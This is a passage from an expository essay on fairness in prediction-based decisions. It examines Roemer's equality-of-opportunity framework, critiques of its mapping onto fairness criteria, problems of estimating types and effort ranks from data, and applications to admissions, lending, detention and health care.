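When ŷ and y lie between 0 and 1, this utility is never above 1, and it falls as the model predicts less crime. The other formula gives a utility above 1 whenever ŷ is more than half of y, and it rises as the model predicts less crime. For a community with y = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 gives a utility of 0.875 if the community is majority-white and 2.25 if it isn't. A prediction of 0.9 gives 0.775 and 3.65.

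Under these formulas, the majority-white communities are the worse-off group for any reasonably accurate model. The baseline pushes predictions towards less crime, which helps the other communities and hurts the majority-white ones. This would explain its poor result. Heidari and colleagues' method can help the worse-off group by predicting more crime in majority-white areas. These formulas are not a plausible model of who suffers from crime predictions. The experiment does show that closing gaps in error can lower the minimum average utility, if people value predictions as the designer supposes. It provides no evidence about how often that happens, or to whom.

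### Is the Rawlsian half Rawlsian?

Arif Khan and colleagues credit Heidari and her co-authors with first formalising equal opportunity for predictors, and say the work inspired their own. But they find "critical mistakes" in it and reject the claim that statistical parity, equalized odds and accuracy parity express Rawls's fair equality of opportunity.

Their main reason is that Rawls's principle governs how institutions shape people's chances over a lifetime, and isn't a test for a single decision. A bank can satisfy equalized odds without doing anything about the schools its applicants went to, and Rawls's principle is largely about such things. This seems right. Heidari and colleagues' Rawlsian definition covers only how a predictor treats people once their qualifications are fixed, even though their description of substantive equal opportunity includes fair access to those qualifications.

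They also deny that Rawls takes an absolute view of effort, and add that even economists who formalise his theory don't read him that way. Both sides cite the same 2009 article by Arnaud Lefranc, Nicolas Pistolesi and Alain Trannoy, from which Heidari and colleagues took their formula. The formula only requires equal prospects for people with equal effort. It doesn't settle how to compare effort between types, so the absolute reading is an addition to it.

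The two schemes classify the criteria very differently. Arif Khan and colleagues assign predictive value parity to formal equality of opportunity, because it gives people with the same score the same chance of a good result regardless of group. They assign equalized odds to the "formal-plus" view, which corrects for errors in the test. They interpret the impossibility results as a conflict between rewarding people fairly for past performance and estimating their future performance fairly. They therefore place predictive value parity under the conception that makes no correction for circumstances, while the other scheme places it in the luck egalitarian row, which makes the deepest correction.

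Despite this, Arif Khan and colleagues say they agree with how Heidari and her co-authors characterise Roemer's model and apply it to prediction. They can consistently accept the definition, which compares people at the same percentile of their types. It is harder to see how they can accept its application, since the proof turns Roemer's condition into a criterion they classify as formal. In their own college example, Khan and colleagues avoid the mistake by comparing applicants at the 80th percentile of each group's actual scores.

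In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) later repaired the proof by dropping the part that came from Roemer. They replaced effort-based utility with a general "justifier", which can be need, responsibility or anything else that justifies inequality. They then derived equalized odds and predictive value parity by requiring equal expected utility for people with the same justifier, without using ranks or subtraction.

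Recent work mostly keeps the comparison of utilities and drops the rest of the mapping. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives Hardt and his co-authors' criterion from equal utility, and shows that the gap in utility between two groups equals the gap in their true positive rates multiplied by the value of a positive decision to someone with a positive label. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) scores policies by the lowest average utility of any group. Heidari and colleagues drew the same form of measure from Roemer, but *First-See-Then-Design* names it after Rawls.

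## Finding the types and the effort ranks in data

To use Roemer's comparison, a designer has to estimate each person's type and their rank within it. The designer can mistake errors in either estimate for differences in effort. Comparing only the average utility of groups does not require ranking anyone.

### How many types can the data support?

Roemer wants researchers to include as many circumstances as they can measure. The effects of any circumstance they leave out show up as differences within types, which the theory attributes to effort. He therefore regards estimates of how much income inequality comes from circumstances as lower bounds. Sweden's register of residents supports more than a thousand types, but he calls this virtually unique and knows of no developing country with data fine enough for a detailed partition.

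Researchers who study predictors usually work with one or two protected attributes. Chzhen and colleagues grouped young Americans by race when they predicted grades, and Feldman and colleagues repaired census data by race and gender. If race is the only circumstance, a rich child and a poor child of the same race belong to the same type, and the procedure treats the rich child's better test score as a sign of greater effort. A college that admits equal shares of each race this way will tend to admit the best-off members of a disadvantaged race.

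Omitting one circumstance can cause a large error. Suppose half of the pupils in a type went to well-funded schools and half to badly funded ones. Scores average 55 in the first half and 45 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A pupil from a badly funded school who scores 45 is at the median of the pupils who shared her circumstances. If the type isn't divided by school funding, she ranks 17 points lower, at the 33rd percentile, because 84% of the pupils from well-funded schools outscore her.

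Splitting the type would fix this, but each split leaves fewer people in each type to rank against one another. In a population of a million, Roemer's 128 types would average about 8,000 people each. Each additional yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of types and halves their average size.

Statisticians can bound the damage with the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*. Suppose a researcher draws n people at random from a type and uses them to estimate what share of the type falls at or below each outcome. The probability that any of these estimated shares is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for ε gives

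ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

| Yes-or-no circumstances added | Number of types | Average people per type | 95% bound on error in a rank |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 128 | 8,192 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 4,096 | 256 | 8.5 points |
| 8 | 32,768 | 32 | 24 points |
| 13 | 1,048,576 | 1 | no ranking possible |

(If the million people were the whole population of interest, their ranks would be exact. The bound matters when they are a sample, or when a bank uses past borrowers to rank new applicants.)

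The table understates the error for the finer partitions, because real types vary in size and some combinations of circumstances are rare. Each bound also covers only one type. A bound that holds for all types at once with 95% probability is wider, at about 2.3 points with 128 types and 15 points with 4,096.

In the school example, splitting a type of 8,192 people is worth doing because it removes an error of 17 percentile points and raises the bound on sampling error only from 1.5 points to 2.1. The split gains little in a type of 256 people whose two halves differ by only 2 points on the test. There, the omitted circumstance misplaces the median pupil by about 4 percentile points, while splitting raises the bound from 8.5 points to 12. More data reduces sampling error but not the error from omitting a circumstance, so a designer with plenty of records has no statistical reason to stop at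 race and gender. There may be a legal reason, since the law often restricts the use of group membership.

The last row of the table has as many types as people. Each person's outcome is then the whole distribution for their type, so under the theory every difference between people comes from circumstances rather than effort. The effort ranks would already be mostly noise with far fewer types than that.

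### Letting the data draw the types

Economists who measure unequal opportunity have the same problem, and usually solve it by choosing a few circumstances themselves. In *The roots of inequality*, Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023) point out that even ten circumstances with three values each would require 59,049 group averages. They instead use an algorithm to divide people into groups.

Their *regression tree* starts with everyone in one group. It tests whether income is statistically independent of each circumstance on a list. It then picks the circumstance with the strongest evidence of a connection to income and splits the group in two at the value that separates incomes most clearly. For example, it might split people by whether their father had a professional job. It repeats these steps within each new group until no connection is strong enough to justify another split. The final groups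 are the types.

The tree splits only if a test is significant at the 1% level after a correction for the number of tests. If the tree tests ten circumstances and the lowest p-value is 0.002, the corrected value is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰, or about 0.02, and the tree doesn't split. Without the correction, a long enough list of irrelevant circumstances would produce some splits by chance.

A single tree can change a lot when a few people enter or leave the data. Brunori and his co-authors therefore also use a *forest* of 200 trees. They grow each tree on a random sample of about 60% of the people and allow only a random selection of circumstances at each split. The forest's prediction for a person is the average of the trees' predictions.

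The comparison used a 2011 survey of household incomes in 31 European countries and covered people aged 30 to 60. The circumstances included the respondent's country of birth, the parents' education and occupations, and whether the family owned its home. Each method was trained on two thirds of a country's sample and predicted incomes in the remaining third. Forests predicted best. Compared with forests, a standard regression with a fixed list of circumstances had a mean squared error 7.8% higher on average, and single trees had one 2.2% higher.

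The choice of method changed the conclusions about countries too. The fixed regression gave higher estimates of inequality of opportunity than the forests in 21 of the 31 countries. Sweden and the Netherlands came out about level with Germany and France under the regression, but as societies with high equality of opportunity under the forests. Brunori and colleagues caution that the survey leaves out some circumstances, so a method that overstates the effect of the measured ones could land closer to the truth by accident. They describe the forest's estimate as the best available lower bound.

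A designer could run the same algorithm with only circumstances as inputs and the label Y as the outcome to predict. But it was built to estimate type averages, which are enough for the minimum-of-means rule but not for Roemer's ranks, which depend on the whole distribution of outcomes within each type. If a circumstance widens the spread of salaries in a type without moving the average, including it doesn't improve predictions of salaries, but it changes many people's ranks. This problem doesn't arise with a yes-or-no label, because the average determines the distribution.

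Forests raise another difficulty because they average 200 different partitions. The averaging makes them predict well, but it leaves each person with 200 possible types and so no single rank within a type. The single tree gives definite types but is somewhat less accurate and very unstable. An applicant might move from the 40th percentile to the 60th because the bank refitted its tree, and it would be hard to explain to them that the new rank reflects their effort.

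A statistical test also detects disadvantage more reliably in large groups than in small ones. The effect of belonging to a tiny minority may be severe and still fail to reach the 1% level because the sample contains too few of its members. The tree then leaves them in a larger type, and their disadvantage appears in the ranking as lack of effort. Brunori and colleagues' simulations show more generally that forests miss relevant splits and understate unequal opportunity when samples are small. A designer can avoid this by forcing certain splits, but must then defend them on moral grounds.

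Researchers also have to choose the list of circumstances the algorithm starts from. Brunori and colleagues leave out age because income gaps between age groups even out over a lifetime, while Roemer included it for smokers. Both choices seem sensible, but neither could have come from the data.

### A childhood as a circumstance

Roemer's view that children below an age of moral consent aren't responsible for what they do makes the list much longer. If researchers studying adult incomes had a complete biography of each person up to that age, he would have them treat the entire biography as a circumstance. (He would prefer responsibility to grow gradually until 18 or so, and uses a single age for simplicity.)

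Defining types by everything in a person's childhood would put everyone in a separate type, because no two people have the same childhood. In practice a researcher has to summarise the biography, and one way is to use a decision tree. The tree would keep the parts of childhood that best predict the outcome and treat the rest as if they were part of effort.

Roemer anticipates the complaint that people would then be responsible for very little, since what they have achieved by 16 may largely determine what they can earn at 30. He replies that societies should spend more on early childhood, so that almost everyone reaches 16 with good skills and a good character, rather than lower the age of consent. If large differences remain, the theory requires compensation for them in adulthood, which he accepts would be radical.

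Suppose a college holds applicants responsible only for what they do after the age of 16, and they apply at 18. It would have to sort them into types partly by their grades at 16, then rank them within each type by what they did in the next two years. A pupil who was excellent at 16 and is still excellent might be at the median of her type, while one who went from poor to average might be near the top of his. A boy whose grades at 16 were low because he had flu during his exams would appear to have worked very hard since. Few colleges would admit students this way. Roemer doesn't ask them to ignore merit. He suggests that if fair admissions lowered standards among surgeons, for example, the remedy would have to begin earlier in life.

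An age of consent therefore works better for decisions about 40-year-olds than for decisions about school leavers. But a lender assessing a 40-year-old would need a record of the applicant's childhood, which lenders don't normally have.

### Which number should the ranking use?

Once the types are fixed, a designer has to rank the members of each type by effort. The designer can base this ranking on a feature, the recorded label or a score.

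Roemer ranks smokers by a feature, the number of years they smoked. Features describe what people did, which is what responsibility seems to be about. Ranking by one feature works when effort has one main component and somebody has recorded it. But a bank that ranked applicants by years of education would measure only a small part of what people do to become able to repay a loan.

Roemer ranks Jack and Jill by income, which is the outcome itself. The nearest equivalent for a predictor is the label, but a bank doesn't know an applicant's label when it has to decide. Yes-or-no labels also produce very coarse rankings. In the bank example, those who would repay fill the top 50% of eastern applicants but only the top 20% of western ones. With ties broken at random, an eastern applicant at the 60th percentile repays and a western one at the 60th percentile defaults, yet the procedure treats them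 as having tried equally hard.

That leaves the score, which exists for every applicant and can take many values. A bank will nearly always have to use it. But the score estimates repayment using whatever helps predict it, including circumstances that aren't on the list. It also depends on the model, so two banks with different predictors can rank the same western applicants differently on the same day, although nobody's effort has changed.

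Ranking also hides how little information a score may be based on. Suppose the western applicants have such short credit records that all their scores fall between 0.48 and 0.52. Their percentiles still run from 0 to 1, so the bank would treat a difference of 0.02 in an uncertain estimate as the difference between average and exceptional effort.

### Biased labels

Ranking people within types completely removes any bias that affects a whole type but keeps its members in order. If an employer marks every woman down by 10 points in appraisals, for example, the women's order and percentiles within their type stay the same.

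It fails when the bias affects only some members. Suppose half the women work for managers who mark them down by 10 points, the other half have fair managers, and fair appraisals would have a standard deviation of 10 in both halves. As in the example of the two schools, the median woman under a biased manager falls to the 33rd percentile among all women. Having a biased manager is an omitted circumstance, but it is harder to add to the list than school funding because employers don't record which managers are biased.

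A predictor trained on these appraisals can extend their bias to workers who have never been appraised. If the biased managers run the night shift, the model may learn to predict poor performance for night-shift workers. It will then give a low score to an unappraised woman on that shift, and her low rank among women will appear to reflect her work.

### Noisy measurements

Measurement noise that differs between types causes harm even when nobody is biased. Suppose effort is normally distributed within types A and B, and a college admits the top 20% of each type by test score. The test measures effort perfectly in A, but in B it adds random error with the same variance as effort. This could happen if applicants from B took the test in a language they were still learning.

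| True effort percentile | Chance of a place in A | Chance of a place in B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50th | 0% | 12% |
| 90th | 100% | 54% |
| 99th | 100% | 87% |

The college admits 20% of each type and satisfies strict percentile equality on the scores it can see, but not on effort. A hard-working applicant from B can lose a place that someone at the same true effort rank in A is certain to get, and some less hard-working members of B get in instead. Applicants admitted from A average 1.40 standard deviations above their type's mean effort, compared with 0.99 for those admitted from B.

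The usual correction for a noisy score, moving it towards the group's average, doesn't help here because it shrinks every B applicant's distance from the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The college needs a better test for B or more information about each applicant.

The college could at least stop treating the measured rank as the true one. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) treats evidence about people only as a source of probabilities about their merits. The college would then give each applicant from B a range of possible ranks, and could use a lottery to reflect its uncertainty about who belongs in the top fifth. This would be more honest, but it wouldn't restore the places that the best applicants from B lose.

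### Luck as a third factor

So far, anything that isn't a circumstance has counted as effort. *Equality of opportunity and luck* (Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy, 2009) adds luck as a third factor. In its model, some random events are acceptable sources of inequality, provided they are *even-handed*, meaning that they favour no type over another among people who make the same effort.

Luck can be divided into four kinds. Someone may be born into a well-connected family, or inherit a talent that their twin lacks. Later, a man may be drafted to fight in Vietnam by a lottery he couldn't escape, or someone may take a risk with full information and lose. Almost everyone agrees that society should compensate for the first kind, but people disagree about the others. Libertarians think people own their talents and may keep what they earn from them. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne thinks justice requires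 only equal prospects at the start of adulthood, which would make a draft lottery acceptable if people from every background face the same odds.

Lefranc and colleagues leave each society to decide which kind of luck belongs where. Write F(y | c, e) for the share of people with circumstances c and effort e whose outcome is y or less. Their strong criterion requires, for any two sets of circumstances c and c′ and for every level of effort,

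F(y | c, e) = F(y | c′, e).

Equality of opportunity requires that people who try equally hard face the same odds, even if their outcomes differ. Roemer's model is the special case without luck. He and his co-authors acknowledged in 2003 that luck "appears as effort" in his method, because the method counts everything that circumstances don't explain as effort.

Adding luck breaks the connection between equal distributions and equal opportunity. Lefranc and colleagues prove this with two types, in which a quarter of each type falls in each column:

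| | Low effort, bad luck | Low effort, good luck | High effort, bad luck | High effort, good luck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second type | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both types have the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in equal shares, so a researcher who sees only outcomes will find perfect equality at every percentile. But low-effort people average 1.5 in the first type and 2 in the second, while high-effort people average 3.5 in the first type and 3 in the second. Ranking by outcome gives the same rank to an unlucky high-effort person from the first type and a lucky low-effort person from the second, since both have an outcome of 3.

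If effort is measured by rank, equal opportunity requires equal distributions across types, so unequal distributions reveal unequal opportunity. But a designer who makes the distribution of scores identical across types has removed one sign of unfairness without showing that people at the same level of effort face the same odds.

Whether luck needs a category separate from circumstances and effort depends partly on what a society believes. Lefranc and colleagues cite a 1990 survey that asked people in fifteen countries why some people live in need. They conclude that treating everything except circumstances as effort roughly fits average American beliefs, but not those in many European countries, where people think luck plays a larger role.

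Roemer prefers to deal with what he calls episodic luck, such as being in the right place at the right time, by measuring more circumstances. This works for luck that leaves a record and affects many people, such as graduating in a recession, but not for a chance meeting on a train. Each added circumstance also leaves fewer people in each type.

Luck can also change how hard people try. Someone whose first business fails through bad luck may never start another. Lefranc and colleagues see an argument for removing this influence from the measure of effort, because people aren't responsible for luck. They also see an argument for leaving it in, because society has decided not to compensate for even-handed luck. The argument for removing it seems stronger when the bad luck was severe and unavoidable.

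### Is a prediction error bad luck?

A borrower who would have repaid but was refused didn't choose the refusal and probably couldn't insure against it, so to them it looks like brute luck. If that luck is also even-handed, Lefranc and colleagues' criterion would permit it.

If the true label Y replaces effort and the prediction Ŷ replaces the outcome, Roemer's criterion becomes equalized odds, much as in Heidari and colleagues' derivation. The bank that refuses 20% of good borrowers on each side of the city treats good borrowers on both sides equally in this sense.

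But unlike a draft lottery, which draws numbers at random, most predictors give the same features the same score every time, so their errors repeat. If a model underestimates people who have just changed careers, a bank that uses it will refuse the same good borrower again next month, and so will every other bank that bought the model, which means this kind of bad luck doesn't even out over the borrower's life.

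The errors may also be correlated with a circumstance that nobody listed. For example, most of the good borrowers the bank refuses in the west may have been raised by parents without bank accounts. Checking for equalized odds between east and west can't reveal that. Economists who look for luck in income data have the same problem, because luck and unmeasured circumstances both end up in the part of income they can't explain.

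The bank also controls the size of the error, because it decides how much to spend on collecting more information or having a person review borderline cases. Nobody decided who would have the chance meeting on the train. It is fair to call the errors luck only if the bank has taken reasonable steps to reduce them and has checked that they don't fall on some unlisted group. Otherwise, calling them luck would excuse the bank's decision not to do more.

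### Selecting people by estimated rank

In 2017 the computer scientists Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu studied selection by rank directly. As *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) describes their rule, a person from one group is preferred to a person from another only if their percentile within their own group is higher. They extended the rule to decision-makers with different amounts of information, in versions that range from *ex ante* to *ex post* fairness. (In general, a rule can be fair ex ante, on average over all the pools of applicants that might have turned up, and still favour the lower-ranked of two people in the pool that did.)

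*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) classes their work as *meritocratic fairness*, which assumes that merit exists and requires that people with more of it never get a smaller reward than people with less. Roemer uses the same procedure for a different reason. He ranks people within types because he thinks nobody is responsible for their type's distribution. A selector could also rank people within groups because the groups' skills can't be compared directly, as when a festival chooses between violinists and poets.

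It is very hard to guarantee that a selector never favours a lower-ranked person when the ranks are estimates. Suppose the selector has data on 256 past applicants of each type, so an estimated rank can be wrong by up to 8.5 points. Ann is at an estimated 80th percentile in type A, and Ben is at an estimated 75th in type B. Ben might really rank higher, so the selector has to give them equal chances. Amy, at an estimated 70th percentile in A, might also rank above Ben, so she must have the same chance as Ben and therefore the same chance as Ann. Since Ann and Amy are both in A, the selector knows that Ann ranks higher but can't give her a better chance.

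The chain continues down the list. If there are enough applicants to fill the gaps, everyone ends up with the same chance, so only a lottery meets the guarantee. A larger sample shortens the steps in the chain but does not break it.

A useful rule therefore has to guarantee less. The selector can allow mistakes between people whose ranks are close and rule them out only for larger gaps. To reliably separate applicants who are 5 points apart, the selector would need errors below 2.5 points in each type, which would take about 3,000 past applicants of each type. Alternatively, the selector can accept a weaker form of fairness in exchange for better choices. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* includes a parameter for this trade-off, which a policymaker can set openly.

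These sample sizes are realistic for a national exam with two types, but not for a firm that hires forty people a year and wants to follow Roemer's advice to include every circumstance.

### Effort as the distance to approval

Other researchers use "effort" to mean the change a person would have to make to be accepted. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a woman whose loan application was rejected and who wants to know how far her credit score must rise to give her, say, an 80% chance of approval. If Y(t) is the decision she would get with a credit score of t, her target is the smallest t for which the expected value of Y(t) is at least 0.8. Her minimum effort is that target minus her present score.

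A female applicant can't observe what would happen at other credit scores, so the method estimates it from applicants who resemble her in everything except gender. If the women in this group would need a higher score than the men, she faces discrimination. Huang and colleagues also compare the scores that all women and all men would need, and average the gap over several levels of approval. They count only the change in score and ignore the money or time she would need to achieve it.

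*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) does include the costs of changing features. It defines effort as the lowest total cost of a feasible set of changes, possibly to several features at once, that would get a refused applicant approved. Features that nobody can change, such as age, get a prohibitive cost. A second version accounts for the effect of one change on other features, so an applicant who raises their income gets credit for the lower debt ratio that follows. A lender achieves *effort parity* when the average effort of refused applicants is the same in each group.

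The calculation is simple for *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating probabilities, which adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of an applicant's odds of repaying. Suppose income is the only feature an applicant can change, each extra $1,000 adds 0.05 to this total, and the bank requires a score, or estimated probability of repaying, of 0.6. An applicant with a score of 0.5 falls short by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and needs about $8,100 more income. An applicant with a score of 0.4 needs about $16,200 more.

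On mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort to be approved than refused men, even when the model satisfied the usual tests of predictions. Adding a penalty for this gap during training more than halved it, with modest changes to the predictions. The version with knock-on effects reduced the gap by over 90%, but lowered accuracy and raised risk by more. They also say that a gap doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment, since one group may be further from approval for reasons related to repayment.

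These measures are based on what a person still has to do, whereas Roemer's rank is based on what they have already done. This difference can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier college example, scores have a mean of 50 in A and 60 in B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and there are places for 20% of applicants. Suppose each extra point on the test takes everyone the same effort.

| Points needed for a place | Single cut-off | Cut-off within each type |
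|---|---:|---:|
| By an applicant from A who scored 55 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| By an applicant from B who scored 55 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| By refused applicants from A, on average | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| By refused applicants from B, on average | 9.9 | 11.9 |

The single cut-off satisfies Huang and colleagues' test, because two applicants who are alike except for their type need the same score. It fails effort parity, because refused members of A are further from the cut-off on average. Separate cut-offs within each type, which Roemer's comparison favours, fail Huang and colleagues' test but satisfy effort parity, though they satisfy it exactly only because scores have the same spread in both types. So a college can't assume that a criterion with "effort" in its name will agree with Roemer's, or that two such criteria will agree with each other.

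Both newer measures are weak at accounting for how hard a change is for different people. An extra $8,100 a year is a different task for a nurse with three children than for a junior banker. Huang and colleagues leave such differences out. Fang and colleagues' weights could include them, but in the formula for logistic regression everyone shares the same weights, so the measure reduces to how far the applicant's score falls short. Roemer's ranking doesn't require an estimate of difficulty, because it compares the nurse only with people who share her circumstances and so face similar difficulties. This works only if the list of circumstances includes her children and the data include enough other nurses like her.

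## Which decisions the comparison suits

A professional basketball team that recruited by percentile would have to sign the best short players as well as the best tall ones, since nobody chooses their height. Roemer thinks people laugh at this idea because a league has few players and millions of fans. He assumes that fans would enjoy the games less if every team had some short players, so he thinks the fans' welfare outweighs fairness to short players. He would still give short players an equal chance of joining high-school teams, because some of them might become successful coaches.

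### Who bears the result

Roemer balances opportunity against merit according to how far a position is from the goods and services that citizens consume. In his view, spending on early education should aim only to equalise what children achieve. High-school admissions should mostly do the same, with some concern for training a skilled workforce. Medical schools should consider both merit and opportunity. Board exams for surgeons should test merit alone, because those who pass start operating on patients immediately.

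Distance from the consumer is only a rough guide. A nursery teacher serves the public as directly as a surgeon does, so the nursery should hire teachers on merit even if it allocates places to children purely to equalise opportunity. A bad teacher harms the children, whereas giving a place to a child who learns little harms hardly anyone else.

Roemer doesn't say how medical schools should weigh merit against opportunity, but a compromise may lower the mean score less than it seems. In the earlier college example, a single cut-off selected 7% of type A and 33% of type B, with a mean score of 70.7. Separate cut-offs selected 20% of each and lowered the mean to 69.0. If a medical school with the same applicants gave everyone in type A 5 extra points, half the gap between the types, it would select about 13% of A and 27% of B, with a mean of 70.3. This would go nearly halfway to equal selection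 rates with about a quarter of the drop in the mean, because the first places reassigned would move between applicants with similar scores.

Roemer imagines a "militant meritocrat" who objects even to fair admissions at high school. This critic argues that if the Bronx High School of Science admits many disadvantaged pupils, medical schools will later have fewer excellent applicants, and surgery boards will have to lower their standards to produce enough surgeons. Roemer treats this as an empirical claim, and if it is true, he would start correcting the disadvantage earlier. He notes that only ten black students passed the entrance exam for Stuyvesant, another selective New York school, in 2020. He suspects that improving elementary schools would help more than lowering the pass mark or offering crash courses for the exam, but that it might not be enough without action on homelessness and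 family poverty.

There is some evidence that correcting for disadvantage late is expensive. Roemer and Trannoy report a calculation by Michael Keane and Roemer about young American men whose parents hadn't finished high school. To raise their college attendance to the level of men whose parents had some college education, the state would have to pay each man about $165,000 to enrol, more than the average cost of college. Roemer and Trannoy conclude that the money would do more good if it were spent earlier in life. But better nursery schools won't produce surgeons for decades, and until then patients will have fewer surgeons if the meritocrat is right and the boards keep their standards.

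### Admission, lending and detention

Arif Khan and colleagues think equal opportunity can guide a predictor only if the decision distributes some social good based on a relevant qualification. Together, this condition and Roemer's question about who bears the result give a test of whether the comparison suits a particular decision.

The comparison suits school admission well, because a place is a good, applicants compete for it on qualifications, and the decision affects other people only later. In their 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues add that universities have a reason to look beyond past results, because they and the student share the cost of developing the student's abilities. They also complain that Roemer gives no guidance on choosing between the top candidates of different groups, which they liken to comparing apples and oranges. This seems wrong, since percentiles allow that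 comparison, and someone at the 95th percentile of one group outranks someone at the 90th percentile of another. Their complaint is fair if the university wants to know which of the two will do better on the course.

Where poor performance would hurt other people, a selector can set a minimum standard first. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a law firm that shortlists every applicant with a paralegal certificate and then chooses whom to interview by lottery. Requiring the certificate protects clients, so the firm can consider fairness when choosing among applicants who have one. A medical school could also set a minimum standard, then choose by percentile within each type instead of by lottery.

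Lending is harder to fit to the comparison because a loan doesn't always benefit the borrower. Arif Khan and colleagues treat it as a benefit, with income, net worth and repayment history as the qualifications. But a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan. The 2021 paper describes a "snowball effect", in which an applicant with bad credit gets a loan at a very high rate, defaults because of the rate, and then gets even worse terms next time.

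Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a refusal is worth 0. In the earlier example, the bank approved 50 of 100 eastern applicants, of whom 40 would repay, and 32 of 100 western applicants, of whom 16 would repay. The average effect per applicant depends on how much a default costs the borrower:

| Cost of a default to the borrower | East | West |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
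| 3 | +0.10 | −0.32 |

If a default counts as −3 for the applicant, western applicants would be better off on average if the bank refused them all. Raising western approvals to 50, to match the east, would lower their average to −0.70 at best, because only 4 of the refused western applicants would repay and at least 14 of the 18 new borrowers would default.

Roemer's theory can handle this if the outcome is how the borrower fares rather than whether the bank approves the loan. On average, a loan helps an applicant of any type only if their chance of repaying is above 3/4. Below that level, ranking high within their type is no reason to lend to them. The bank might do more for western applicants by offering smaller loans or lower rates, which would make default less likely and less damaging.

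Arif Khan and colleagues also point out that banks need customers who will repay, rather than those who would have repaid with better luck. They therefore want lenders to ignore irrelevant characteristics and use tests that are equally accurate for every group, without correcting for past disadvantage. This approach is reasonable for a private bank. A government that wants to compensate people for where they grew up could guarantee their loans, so that taxpayers rather than the bank cover the losses.

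The comparison does not suit pretrial detention based on predicted reoffending. Detention burdens the defendant, and if the court releases the wrong person, a stranger may get hurt. If we treat release as the good and low risk as the qualification, the percentile comparison requires the court to detain the same share of each type. Suppose it detains the riskiest 30% of each type, and the cut-off is a 25% risk of reoffending in type A and 45% in type B. The court then detains someone from A with a 30% risk and releases someone from B with a 40% risk. A college can defend this kind of reversal because it rewards effort, but the court detained the person from A because of the danger they posed, and it released someone more dangerous.

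If the outcome is release, releasing every defendant maximizes Roemer's objective function, the mean-of-minimums rule, because it includes only defendants' outcomes. The court would have to add a limit on expected crimes, and Roemer's theory doesn't specify what that limit should be.

Arif Khan and colleagues try to fit COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, to their condition by supposing that it allocates counselling and similar help. They offer this only as an illustration and say that nobody should use such an algorithm. In their example, people would get help according to how likely they are to reoffend. That is a measure of their need for help rather than a qualification for it, so even this version doesn't meet the condition.

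### Judging by type without deciding by type

Roemer applies his theory to health care, even though patients don't qualify for treatment by merit. This works because he uses types to judge the health ministry's policy, not to decide which patient to treat. Arif Khan and colleagues' condition is therefore sensible when people are ranked for selection, but too restrictive for Roemer's objective function.

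The health ministry from earlier divides a fixed budget between treating cancer and treating tuberculosis, which only the poor get. Roemer restricts the ministry to policies that satisfy *horizontal equity*, under which everyone with the same disease at the same severity gets the same treatment, whatever their circumstances or habits.

In Roemer and Trannoy's figures, the equal-opportunity policy spends more per case of tuberculosis and less per case of cancer than the policy that maximises average life expectancy. For both policies to use the full budget of $3,000 per person, there must be about 42 cases of cancer and 21 of tuberculosis per 100 people. At those rates, tuberculosis takes about $2,714 of every $3,000 under the equal-opportunity policy and about $2,203 under the other. All the spending on tuberculosis goes to the poor, even though doctors don't ask whether patients are poor.

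In *Equity in Health Care Delivery*, Roemer (2013) argues that horizontal equity, which means treating patients with the same condition alike, is neither sufficient nor necessary for justice in health care. It isn't sufficient because a ministry that spent nothing on tuberculosis would still treat all tuberculosis patients alike. Oliver (2001) gives a more realistic case from Britain, where the formulae for health funding aimed at equal access for equal need. Health inequalities can widen under that principle because better-informed and better-educated people are better at using the care on offer. Horizontal equity isn't necessary either, because a ministry might narrow the gap in life expectancy further by spending more on poor cancer patients than on rich ones.

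A ministry that accepts horizontal equity for the sake of privacy and trust can still find out what it gives up by treating everyone with a disease alike. Roemer suggests taking the personal details of a small random sample of patients, working out the best policy with and without those details, and comparing the results.

A designer can treat predictors in the same way. Let Φ be the set of all feasible policies, B the subset that ignore type, and W(φ) the value of the objective function, which the designer calculates by type for every policy. Then

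max over φ in B of W(φ) ≤ max over φ in Φ of W(φ).

The best blind predictor can't beat the best predictor overall, but it may be the best one that the law or applicants' trust allows.

Suppose the college from the earlier example also has school grades, which have the same distribution in both types and are unrelated to test scores within each type. If it uses only test scores, it selects 7% of type A and 33% of type B. If it weights scores and grades equally, it selects about 11% of A and 29% of B, and if it uses only grades, it selects 20% of each. All three rules treat applicants with the same record alike. The college chooses the weights by looking at results by type, much as the ministry chooses how much to spend on each disease. If the test predicts who will cope with the course, the college loses that information by ignoring it.

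Roemer (2002) applied the same idea to income tax. He and his co-authors sorted men into types by their parents' education, but considered only tax systems that applied the same rate and the same lump-sum transfer to everyone. For the United States, they found that the best marginal rate was about 65%, compared with an actual rate of about 24%. For Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Germany, the best rate was zero, because incomes before tax differed so little between types that redistribution wasn't worth the resulting reduction in work. Roemer notes that these results depend on considering only such simple tax systems. If governments could also use more complicated taxes, he thinks probably none of the countries would count as having fully equalised opportunity.

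Leaving type out of a decision can also backfire. Some American employers are not allowed to ask about criminal records in the first stage of hiring. According to Arif Khan and colleagues, field studies found that these employers guessed who had one, which hurt young black men without a record and helped white applicants with one. Similarly, one "gender-blind" algorithm penalised applicants who seemed to be women, including men with long hair. Detecting either problem requires comparing results by type.

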